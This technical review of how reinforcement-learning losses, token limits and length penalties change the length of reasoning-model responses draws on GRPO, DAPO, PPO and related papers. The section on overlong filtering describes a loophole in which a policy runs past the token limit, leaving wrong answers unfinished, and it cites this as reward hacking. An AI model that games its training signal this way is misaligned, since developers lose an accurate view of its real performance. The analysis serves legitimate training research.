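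Liu and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides each response's loss by a fixed constant, such as the token limit, and drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Another correction, the token-level loss, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which is equivalent to dividing each response's loss by the group's average length.

The table gives the weights for the two wrong answers, leaving out factors that apply to the whole group. The weights are calculated with an advantage of −1 throughout, a constant of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO, and an average length of 550 tokens.

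| Loss | Each token, 100-token answer | Each token, 1,000-token answer | Whole 100-token answer | Whole 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Token-level loss | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.18 | −1.82 |

Both corrections give every token in the two answers the same weight. The long answer then counts ten times as much as the short one, as it should, because it has ten times as many token probabilities to change.

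To test their correction, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, responses grew while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On benchmarks, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy and produced much shorter wrong answers, where the derivation predicts the largest effect.

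This comparison changes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation could also affect length, because it gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The shorter wrong answers suggest that the length division is the cause, but a run that changed only the length division would be better evidence.

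Liu and colleagues found the same bias in software for PPO, GRPO's predecessor. PPO's published objective does not divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations they examined do. One was from Open-Reasoner-Zero, where training with a simple correctness reward had also lengthened responses. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

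### Why the token-level loss can lengthen or shorten responses

The token-level loss comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They argued that under GRPO's loss, the policy learned too little from good long solutions and was penalized too little for overlong responses full of gibberish and repetition. They report that the new loss made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. When they added the recipe's techniques one at a time, this loss raised the score on the 2024 AIME only from 41 to 42.

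Other researchers disagree about how the token-level loss affects length. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that it consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, without necessarily improving accuracy. The paper suggests that feedback at each token encourages the model to keep writing to collect more reward. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which gives one score for the whole response.

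A simpler explanation is how the loss weights responses by length. *HISPO* (2026) points out that the token-level loss gives more total weight than GRPO does to responses of above-average length, and less to shorter ones. This applies to both correct and wrong answers. The extra weight makes long responses more common if the long ones in a group are mostly correct, and rarer if they are mostly wrong.

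Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. According to *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), long wrong answers can dominate the token-level update, and if the trainer also lets token probabilities fall further than usual in one step, the policy can lose variety and its responses can get shorter.

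*λ-GRPO* (2025), which learns token weights during training, treats response length as a sign of how the loss weights tokens rather than of ability. That claim is too strong, because under the token-level loss the effect on length also depends on which responses are correct.

### The argument from PPO

Fatemi and colleagues argue that PPO lengthens responses when answers are wrong and shortens them when answers are right. Unlike GRPO, PPO gives each token its own advantage. A separate value network predicts the final reward from the text so far, and PPO combines the changes in that prediction into each token's advantage. A setting called λ, often 0.95, gives later changes less weight.

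Suppose the prediction hardly moves until the last token, where the actual reward arrives. Let R be the reward minus the last prediction. The last token gets an advantage of R, the one before it 0.95R, the one before that 0.95²R, and so on. Over a long response these add up to about

R / (1 − λ) = 20R

If the software then averages over T tokens, the result is 20R/T. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the average advantage is −0.1 at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000. The loss is the negative of this average, so it falls as the wrong answer gets longer. For a correct answer, R is positive, so the loss is lowest when the answer is short.

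The T in this result comes from the same division that Liu and colleagues identified as a departure from PPO's objective. Without that division, the total is about 20R at any length and the preference disappears. Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless object to Liu and colleagues' account of GRPO, because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the total loss, but Liu and colleagues' claim was about the push on each token, which does get weaker. Fatemi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in their own analysis of GRPO, finding that negative advantages favour longer responses and that the shorter of two similar correct answers usually gets the stronger push.

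The PPO argument also needs strong assumptions about the value network. Fatemi and colleagues assume that its prediction changes by at most a small ε at each token, which leaves an error of up to about 20ε. For a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, the length effect is guaranteed to exceed that error only if ε is below 0.0005. A prediction that fell from 0.5 to 0 over the response would change by 0.0005 per token on average. So the argument is most secure when the value network's prediction barely changes in response to the tokens the policy generates.

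To test this, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. As responses grew longer, the loss fell. Better accuracy cannot explain the growth, since no answer was correct.

It is weaker evidence that the falling loss caused the growth. If every answer earns −0.5, the value network should gradually learn to predict −0.5. R then approaches zero, and the loss falls even if length stays the same.

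### Training on problems the model can sometimes solve

Fatemi and colleagues concluded that a model should train first on hard problems to build ability, although this lengthens responses, and then on problems it can sometimes solve, to make its responses concise. They tested the two phases on different models.

In the second phase, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained with PPO on just eight mathematics problems. The reward was +1 for a correct boxed answer, −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer, and −1 for no boxed answer, with no term for length.

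| Benchmark | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |
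| Average | 57.0 → 58.4 | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6 → 72.1 | 5,249 → 3,149 |

Average length fell by 54% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one, while average accuracy rose slightly. That rise comes entirely from the multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell on all three mathematics benchmarks, by about two percentage points on average. Fatemi and colleagues also selected the saved version of each model that they reported for its short responses and reasonable accuracy, so the table shows a favourable point on the trade-off between length and accuracy.

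For the first phase, they used four problems to train Qwen models that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33% to 63%. These accuracy results do not show that the first phase lengthens responses. The argument that it does is based on the run with unsolvable problems.

### How a model that answers directly drifts into thinking

The best evidence that rewarding correctness alone can lengthen responses comes from models with two modes. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can either write a long chain of thought before answering or answer directly. To request a direct answer, the software puts an empty pair of think tags at the end of the prompt. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in this direct mode, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They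 used GRPO with the token-level loss, which does not divide each response's loss by its own length.

Responses still grew. In the eight-billion-parameter model, average length rose from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and reflection phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The same model in thinking mode scored 74% with responses of 16,000 tokens or more. So the model met Hanna and Corrado's condition before training began, because it already did much better after thinking.

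Zhu and colleagues argue that training mostly gave the direct mode access to reasoning that the thinking mode already had. They multiplied the change training made to the weights by up to three. At three times the change, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag, which the untrained model never wrote in 1,260 direct responses. Accuracy peaked at 72%, just below the thinking mode's 74%.

They then looked for the part of the network's activity that differs most between the two modes. While the trained model was writing, they replaced only this part with the untrained model's values. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy and cut average length from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, reversing about two thirds of the growth. Replacing a random part of the same size had almost no effect on accuracy.

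To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 direct responses to each of 256 questions from the untrained model. Within groups of five responses to the same question, correct answers resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than wrong ones did. They then made a single training update and measured how far it moved the network's activity towards thinking mode, on a scale from 0 (direct mode) to 1 (thinking mode).

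| Weights given to the responses | Movement towards thinking mode |
|---|---|
| Actual GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| The same weight for every response | +0.0006 |

The shuffled run had the same responses and lengths as the real one and differed only in that its advantages were no longer linked to correct answers. Without that link, the movement towards thinking disappeared. This suggests that correctness caused the movement, although the test covers only one update and measures internal activity instead of length.

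The same drift appeared in Mellum 2 Instruct, a JetBrains model meant to answer briefly, alongside a separate model for explicit reasoning. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe an early training run in which the Instruct model began reasoning at length in its ordinary answers, without think tags. One mathematics response contained a string of second thoughts, most beginning with "wait". The recipe already used the token-level loss and did not divide by the standard deviation, so neither of the biases that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO can explain this.

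Kojic and colleagues responded by penalizing reflection words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", but only on tasks where such words did not belong in the answer. The penalty reduced the reward for correct answers in three steps as the number of these words rose. Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained an average of 7.3 reflection words without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

This penalty seems to have removed about 70% of the text, although it did not depend on length. The rate fell from 0.75 to 0.21 reflection words per 1,000 characters, which implies that average length fell from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The policy could have avoided the penalty without writing less, by second-guessing itself in other words. Some of the removed text may have been useful checking.

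### When responses shrink

Hanna and Corrado's condition also suggests that reasoning might disappear when a model is just as accurate without it. A reward for correct answers then does not favor reasoning, and a small pressure from another source can remove it.

Longer reasoning may not help with some questions about sound. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions about recordings. They note that accurate listening is enough for some of these questions, and that extra reasoning then adds a risk of invented detail. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 65.2% to 75.2% when they rewarded only the final answer and the layout, not the quality of the reasoning.

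Yu and colleagues warn that in this kind of training, reasoning length can grow without limit or undergo "degenerate collapse." Their reward balances credit for meeting detailed criteria about the reasoning, which lengthens it, against a penalty for length. They report that reasoning settled at a stable length and that accuracy on the same benchmark reached 78%.

When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four problems it could not solve, the model soon produced responses of fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so the only remaining term was the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller drift penalty. That cannot fully explain the shortening, because a model that has not moved from the reference incurs no drift penalty. Their plot tracks the shortest responses, so it is less clear how far the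 average fell.

With the same starting model, PPO had made responses longer on unsolvable problems. So whether responses lengthen or shorten depends on the algorithm, even when the policy never finds a correct answer.

### How much of the growth each explanation accounts for

While accuracy is still rising, responses probably lengthen mostly because longer reasoning produces more correct answers. Responses grew under Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, and they nearly tripled in length in Zhu and colleagues' largest model, although neither method divides by response length. Shuffling the advantages provides the most direct evidence, because it removed the drift without changing the loss.

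The loss function better explains why responses, especially wrong ones, keep getting longer after accuracy levels off. This continued growth was the main difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiment. PPO could also lengthen responses when there were no correct answers to learn from. The token-level loss removes the length bias but does not guarantee shorter responses.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was far larger than the models in these experiments and trained for longer, so we can only guess exactly how much of its growth in response length each explanation accounts for. Its accuracy rose along with response length for much of training, which suggests that the first explanation accounts for a large part of the growth.

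Even that part need not be useful reasoning. GRPO reinforces an unnecessary paragraph in a correct response as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Fatemi and colleagues' second phase suggests how much unnecessary text can build up. Training on eight problems removed about half the tokens from the smaller model's responses and lowered its accuracy in mathematics by about two percentage points.

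## Token limits during training and the treatment of cut-off answers

Some rollouts never reach an end marker because the model keeps repeating itself. Every training run therefore has a token limit, and the software cuts off any rollout that reaches it. Developers usually set the limit based on computing time. According to *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes the training of two mathematics and programming models, generating rollouts takes about 80% of training time when the reasoning is long. If the trainer waits for a whole batch before each update, a few very long rollouts delay the update.

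Researchers often set the token limit according to the hardware they have rather than how long they think an answer should be. *PAEC* (2026), for example, used a limit of 3,072 tokens because computing power was limited, and about a tenth of responses reached it at the start of training. The paper acknowledges that the limit may select against long responses, although the reward has no length term.

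### How zero reward penalises length

A checker can't find a final answer in a response that stops halfway. Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a cut-off response therefore scores 0, even if its reasoning was sound and needed only another 200 tokens. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) writes the average reward on a prompt as a product:

average reward = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy of the responses that finish)

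The policy can raise its average reward by finishing more responses or by getting more of the finished ones right. If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are right, the average reward is 0.42. If training raises the share that finish to 90% but only 60% of those are right, the average reward rises to 0.54.

Something similar happened in the first stage of Skywork's own training, which had a limit of 8,000 tokens. At the start of the stage, about 40% of responses were cut off. Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose because far more responses finished, but the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply and began to recover only later. Part of the fall may be due to finished responses covering more hard problems, since these take longer to answer and a policy that finishes more often will finish more of them.

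A token limit can be harsher than a per-token penalty. In the earlier example, the careful approach of 4,000 tokens still scored higher than the quick one of 1,000 when the penalty was small enough. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the careful approach always scores 0, so the quick one scores higher even if it is right only 10% of the time.

A token limit directly penalizes only answers that exceed it, but it also discourages average lengths somewhat below it. Length varies from one sample to the next, so a policy that averages 2,800 tokens will often exceed a limit of 3,000.

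If all five rollouts in a group are heading toward the right answer but two hit the token limit, GRPO penalizes those two as heavily as if they had been wrong. If all five hit the limit, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common when the limit is tight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used a limit of 4,000 tokens to train a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At the start, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on nearly half of the prompts, mainly because they were too long.

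*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) avoids this problem by putting several problems into one rollout, so that answers completed before the cut still count. If four rollouts with three problems each reach the token limit after zero, one, two and one correct answers, they score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and these scores still separate better rollouts from worse ones. This works only if the trainer keeps cut-off rollouts in the loss.

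### Four ways to treat a cut-off answer

A trainer can score a cut-off response as wrong, leave it out of the loss, make the model answer immediately, or penalise length increasingly as the response nears the limit. The choice matters mostly because it determines how a cut-off response ranks against one that finishes with a wrong answer.

The table gives the advantages for a group with two correct answers, one wrong answer and two cut-off responses. The three finished responses are short enough to avoid any gradual penalty.

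| Treatment of the cut-off responses | Each correct answer | Wrong answer | Each cut-off response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.10 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Left out of the loss, but counted as 0 in the group mean | +1.10 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Left out of the loss and the group mean | +0.58 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Forced to answer, one right and one wrong | +0.73 | −1.10 | +0.73 or −1.10 |
| *DAPO*'s gradual penalty | +1.05 | −0.26 | −0.92 |

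**Leaving the rollout out of the loss.** *DAPO* calls this treatment overlong filtering. The case for it is that a sound argument shouldn't count as a mistake because it was long. But the table shows a loophole. A wrong answer lowers the probability of the text that led to it, while running past the limit has no consequence, so a response that is probably going wrong gets a better average advantage by never finishing.

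The size of the loophole depends on which responses count toward the group mean. In this group, the mean is 2/3 if it covers only finished responses and 2/5 if it also counts the cut-off ones as failures. With a mean of 2/3, a response with an even chance of being right has an expected advantage of −0.29 if it finishes, so it does better by running on. With a mean of 2/5, its expected advantage is +0.18, so it does better by finishing.

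Skywork's experiments fit this arithmetic. When the mean reward covered only finished responses, the accuracy of those responses rose, but more and more responses hit the limit and overall training accuracy fell. Skywork calls this a form of reward hacking. Counting cut-off responses in the mean gave results between those of this method and those of giving cut-off responses zero reward. All three methods reached the same accuracy when tested with a 32,000-token limit, so Skywork kept zero reward, which also produced shorter responses.

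Results elsewhere are mixed. Filtering cut-off responses out of the loss raised *DAPO*'s score on the 2024 AIME from 30 to 36. *VL Norm* (2025) found that, with a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, filtering gave the longest responses and no benefit. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that filtering every cut-off response when training for programming made length grow faster towards the limit, while performance rose quickly and then declined. Performance was steadier and ended higher when the filtering was selective, for instance when repetitive responses were kept in the loss.

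In the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze argues against filtering because people who use the finished model also get its long and repetitive responses, so training should not ignore them. The post also quotes the documentation of verl, a training library, which states that most of the *DAPO* experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the gradual penalty. The six-point gain is therefore evidence that filtering improved a basic GRPO run, but not that the final recipe needed it.

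**Forcing an answer.** When a rollout reaches the token limit, the software appends an end-of-reasoning marker and the first words of a final answer. The model completes the answer from its reasoning so far, and the checker scores it. Partial reasoning can then earn credit, and scores can still differ within a group in which every rollout reached the limit. However, this method puts less pressure on the model to learn to finish unaided. Where answers are easy to guess, as in multiple-choice tests, it will also reward some lucky guesses.

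**Penalising length near the limit.** *DAPO* adds a term to the correctness score. With L as the response's length, L_max as the token limit and L_cache as the width of a penalty zone just below it, the term is

R_length = 0 if L ≤ L_max − L_cache

R_length = ((L_max − L_cache) − L) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max

R_length = −1 if L > L_max

*DAPO* set the limit to 20,480 tokens and the zone to 4,096, so the penalty begins at 16,384. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone:

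R_length = (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5

*DAPO* scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, so this response gets +0.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit gets 0, still better than any wrong answer. A cut-off response gets −2, worse than a short wrong answer. This closes the loophole in filtering, and a policy nearing the limit scores higher by stopping and guessing than by being cut off.

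With filtering already in place, the penalty raised *DAPO*'s AIME score from 38 to 41. In *VL Norm*'s experiment, which used a penalty zone 2,048 tokens wide, the penalty produced the shortest responses. According to the paper, it limited both exploration and performance.

### Tightening the limit on purpose

Developers can also use a token limit deliberately to shorten responses. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to further train models that already wrote long reasoning. They gave zero reward to any response without a correct answer inside the limit, and they included the limit in the prompt. The training set was small, with 2,470 competition problems.

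A sudden cut to 2,000 tokens would leave many groups with only zero rewards, so Hou and colleagues also tried lowering the limit in steps, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each step, they kept the saved version of the model with the shortest responses, as long as its accuracy on older AIME problems had not fallen by more than a tenth.

Liu, Dong and colleagues used a single limit, usually 4,000 tokens, and changed the training algorithm. They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, loosened the cap on how far an unlikely token's probability can rise in one update, and discarded groups in which all rollouts scored the same. As responses shrank, accuracy on the AIME kept falling with ordinary GRPO normalisation, but began to recover after about 100 steps with batch-wide normalisation. The full recipe recovered the rest of the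 lost accuracy.

Both studies tested the trained models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, far higher than in training. Hou and colleagues averaged results over four mathematics benchmarks, and Liu, Dong and colleagues over five.

| Study and starting model | Training limit | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 4,000 → 3,000 → 2,000 | 29.4 → 27.1 | 56.8 → 57.4 | 10,355 → 3,574 |
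| Hou and colleagues: DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 4,000 → 3,000 → 2,000 | 40.3 → 36.5 | 65.7 → 63.2 | 5,914 → 3,370 |
| Hou and colleagues: QwQ, 32B | 4,000 → 3,000 → 2,000 | 78.8 → 72.5 | 85.6 → 82.4 | 8,763 → 4,494 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 4,000 | 29.8 → 34.4 | 51.7 → 56.7 | 10,499 → 2,466 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 4,000 | 55.4 → 55.6 | 68.0 → 69.7 | 7,747 → 2,405 |
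| Liu, Dong and colleagues: Nemotron, 8B | 6,000 | 66.4 → 63.5 | 73.4 → 73.4 | 5,996 → 2,735 |

The token savings were large in every case. Lowering the token limit in steps gave DeepScaleR an average accuracy of 63.2%, compared with 61.7% when it was trained at 2,000 tokens directly, but it didn't help QwQ. QwQ's responses to AIME problems could be shortened from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but past a certain point its accuracy dropped steeply.

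The models still exceeded the limit after training. The distilled model, trained at 2,000 tokens, averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems. AIME accuracy fell in all three models, and by 6.3 points in the strongest, so Hou and colleagues' conclusion that pruning does not hurt deep thinking is too generous.

Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude instead that poor optimisation, not the limit itself, causes the loss of accuracy. Their improvements over plain GRPO partly support this, but their two clear successes are models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had not yet had reinforcement learning of their own. Reinforcement learning usually improves such models, and the improvement can hide accuracy lost to the limit. The stronger Nemotron model lost almost three points on the AIME. They attribute this to public training problems that were too easy for it, and they recovered the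 loss by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model. Responses were then 46% shorter than at the start instead of 55%.

### Raising the limit in stages

Other developers instead start with a low limit, because short rollouts take little compute, and raise it when progress stalls. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR this way, starting from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The limit was 8,000 tokens at first, 16,000 from step 1,040 and 24,000 from step 1,520. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

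The run took 3,800 hours on A100 processors. DeepScaleR estimates that replicating DeepSeek-R1's training at this model size would take at least 70,000. Comparing the two figures overstates the savings from staging, because the estimate assumes about 8,000 steps at 32,000 tokens or more and because DeepScaleR began from a model that could already reason.

DeepScaleR is a useful comparison for the table above because it used the same starting model and the same collection of problems as Liu, Dong and colleagues. Their model, trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, scored 34.4% on the AIME and used 3,551 tokens per problem. DeepScaleR scored 40.3% when Hou and colleagues tested it, and used 9,463 tokens per problem. Training with the short limit therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy below the starting model's, but it does seem to give lower accuracy than reinforcement learning can reach with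 a longer limit. The recipes differ in other ways too, including the number of steps.

Skywork ran a more controlled test of staging on a seven-billion-parameter distilled model. One run kept the limit at 16,000 tokens throughout, and the other raised it from 8,000 to 16,000 at step 540. Both ended near 60% on the AIME, but the staged run took about 100 fewer hours to train over 1,000 steps. In Skywork's main run, the 8,000-token stage cut average response length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without lowering accuracy at a test limit of 32,000. Length and accuracy both rose in the later stages.

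*AceReason-Nemotron* reports that with a limit of 8,000 tokens, its seven-billion-parameter model got worse at first and took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. Within 500 steps of raising the limit to 16,000, average length rose from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 and AIME accuracy from 55% to 62%. The model had scored 55.5% before any of this training, so the first stage had roughly returned it to its starting accuracy. That stage still helped, because runs that started at 16,000 or 24,000 tokens did worse.

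Some developers raise the token limit automatically. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model that uses tools, raises it whenever more than 10% of rollouts hit it. The limit went from 48,000 tokens to 72,000 and then 96,000, and accuracy improved after each increase. But in *R-Horizon* (2025), raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses considerably longer and barely improved accuracy, although that stage lasted only 280 steps.

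### What a fixed limit costs above the limit

A model trained with a single, fixed token limit may lose the ability to benefit from a higher limit later. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tests models at several token budgets, which are limits applied when the model is used. Training on the competition problems used for DeepScaleR raised accuracy by 41.3 points at a budget of 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22.3 points at a budget of 64,000.

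Raising the token limit from 8,000 to 64,000 improved the original model's score by about 64 points more than the trained model's. A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see a large improvement from training and no sign of a problem.

The paper separates three effects of training with a fixed token limit: accuracy at low budgets can improve, reasoning can become more efficient, and the model can gain less from extra tokens. It calls only the third "budget internalization". A model that wrote little on easy problems and still used 60,000 tokens well on a hard one would be efficient without having internalized its budget.

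The effect of a token limit depends heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. DeepScaleR's harder problems produced the biggest gain within the limit, but training on simpler problems preserved the model's ability to reason past it. The paper attributes this to how often rollouts are cut off. Hard problems need long reasoning, so many rollouts hit the limit and the model learns to treat it as fixed, while most rollouts on easy problems finish before reaching it.

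This rules out a low limit causing the damage regardless of what the model trains on. It is weaker evidence that cut-offs cause the damage, because hard problems also change the model more in other ways, as the larger gain within the limit suggests.

Another reason to doubt that a better treatment of cut-off responses would solve the problem is that the token limit restricts which responses can be generated, before any rule scores them. Filtering out cut-off responses removes the penalty for long reasoning, but every complete correct answer that the trainer reinforces still fits within the limit. Forcing an answer at the limit can reward reasoning that fills the whole budget, but not reasoning beyond it.

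These results are hard to reconcile with Skywork's, where training at 8,000 tokens did not hurt performance at 32,000, even though 40% of responses were cut off at first. The starting model may explain the difference. Skywork's had learned by imitation and could still improve, which could have offset a loss. A model that benefits greatly from extra tokens also has more to lose. The test budgets differ too, and a loss may appear only when the model can use far more than 32,000 tokens.

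In the later stages of Skywork and *AceReason-Nemotron*, responses lengthened and accuracy rose soon after the token limit was raised, which suggests that the habit is at least partly reversible. This is only an inference, because the evidence comes from different training runs than the one that showed the loss.

In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on some mathematical topics and tested them on others. As they raised the token limit in training, accuracy on the familiar topics levelled off, while accuracy on unfamiliar topics could keep improving well past that point. A developer who chose the limit by testing only on familiar topics would therefore set it too low.

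Part of their explanation is that more steps can narrow down which solution a model learns. In a toy version, a model must learn a cycle through 2,311 items after seeing every step except one. A model that maps each item directly to the next can fit all the examples and still get the missing step wrong. But if it must produce each answer by applying one rule k times, then for at least three quarters of values of k from 2,310 up, the true cycle is the only rule that fits. The result is exact for that task, but a language model's reasoning resembles the task only loosely, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

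### Finishing in time or solving more problems

Token limits also make benchmark gains harder to interpret. If a trained model scores higher than its base model under an 8,000-token limit, it may have become better at mathematics, or it may just finish its answers within that limit more often.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates these possibilities for twenty released models, comparing each with its base at the token limit used in training and at the next budget up. It splits each accuracy gain into finishing (completing more responses within the budget), reliability (getting problems right more consistently), and reach (solving problems that the base almost never solves). The study covers mathematics and physics, and its base models already reason at length before answering.

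"Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach" finds that not all of the gain comes from fitting responses into the token budget. On physics, reliability still rose when the budget was large enough for the base model to finish its responses. Gains in reach were much rarer. Even QuestA and KnowRL, two recipes meant to help with problems that are otherwise too hard, extended it only slightly.

The study also tried to directly extend the range of problems a model could solve. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems that the base model almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in five different ways. This changed the model during training, but on new problems it gave no clear benefit beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper notes that the experiment was small.

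A test limit can also hide an improvement. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, using a test limit of 4,352 tokens. The GRPO models wrote more, so more of their answers were cut off and counted as wrong. On familiar problems, GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points when the paper counted every cut-off answer from the fine-tuned models as correct and every one from the GRPO models as wrong. On unfamiliar problems, between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers were cut off, and the paper draws no conclusion from those scores. The check used on familiar problems is easy to copy, and many comparisons at a short limit would probably fail it.

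### When shorter answers are worth the loss

Short limits can be defended on the grounds that accuracy at 64,000 tokens matters little if nobody will pay for responses that long. If a product cuts responses off at 8,000 tokens anyway, its users get the 41.3-point gain in *Budget Internalization* and never encounter the loss at 64,000. The argument is also strong where extra tokens help little, as in the last stage of *R-Horizon* or in the long wrong answers that Liu, Dong and colleagues' training shortened most.

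The case for a low token limit is weaker for hard problems. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that as training lengthened responses to competitive programming problems, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average length. Each doubling of length therefore adds the same number of points, so going from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 gains as much as going from 4,000 to 8,000 but takes four times as many extra tokens. The paper presents this as a regularity of its own set-up, not a general law. Where it holds, extra tokens keep improving accuracy at any length, but the gain per token shrinks until it no longer justifies the added computation.

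Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the saved tokens are better used for more attempts. On the AIME, their seven-billion-parameter model could generate 256 short responses to a problem in 85 seconds, and at least one was correct for 83% of problems. The original model took 221 seconds to reach the same percentage with 16 long responses.

That result helps anyone who needs an answer quickly, but the short responses use more tokens in total. At each model's average AIME length, 256 short responses come to about 827,000 tokens and 16 long ones to about 212,000. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the short responses took less time and fewer tokens, at about 455,000 against 1,083,000. In either case, the user also needs a way to tell which attempt is right, which may be easy for code with a full set of tests but isn't for most questions.

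## Penalties on length

A length penalty gives a correct answer of 2,000 tokens a higher reward than a correct answer of 6,000, whereas a token limit does not affect the relative reward of responses that fit within it. The penalty can therefore shorten responses that are already well below the limit.

Anyone designing such a penalty has to choose what to compare a response's length with. The simplest choice is zero, so that every token costs something. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses this flat charge:

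R_length = −0.5 × (response length / maximum length)

Some length-based rewards compare a response's length with a fixed target. LASER, the method in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), adds a bonus to any correct answer shorter than a set length. Other rewards compare a response with the other rollouts for the same prompt, so 6,000 tokens may count as long for one problem and short for another.

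The developer can apply the penalty to all rollouts or gate it, so that it applies only to correct answers, or only to correct answers on problems the policy usually solves. The developer can subtract the penalty from the reward or use it as a multiplier. The penalty's strength can stay fixed, start at zero and switch on later, or vary with the current length of responses.

### Two early formulas

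Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a reasoning model. Their rule compares each rollout with the shortest and the longest in its group:

score = 0.5 − (L − L_shortest) / (L_longest − L_shortest)

The score runs from +0.5 for the shortest rollout to −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer receives its score. A wrong answer receives its score only if it is negative, and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers are never rewarded for being short. The trainer multiplies the result by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

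Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, charge only correct answers:

reward = 1 − α × σ((L − mean) / standard deviation) if the answer is correct

reward = 0 if it is wrong

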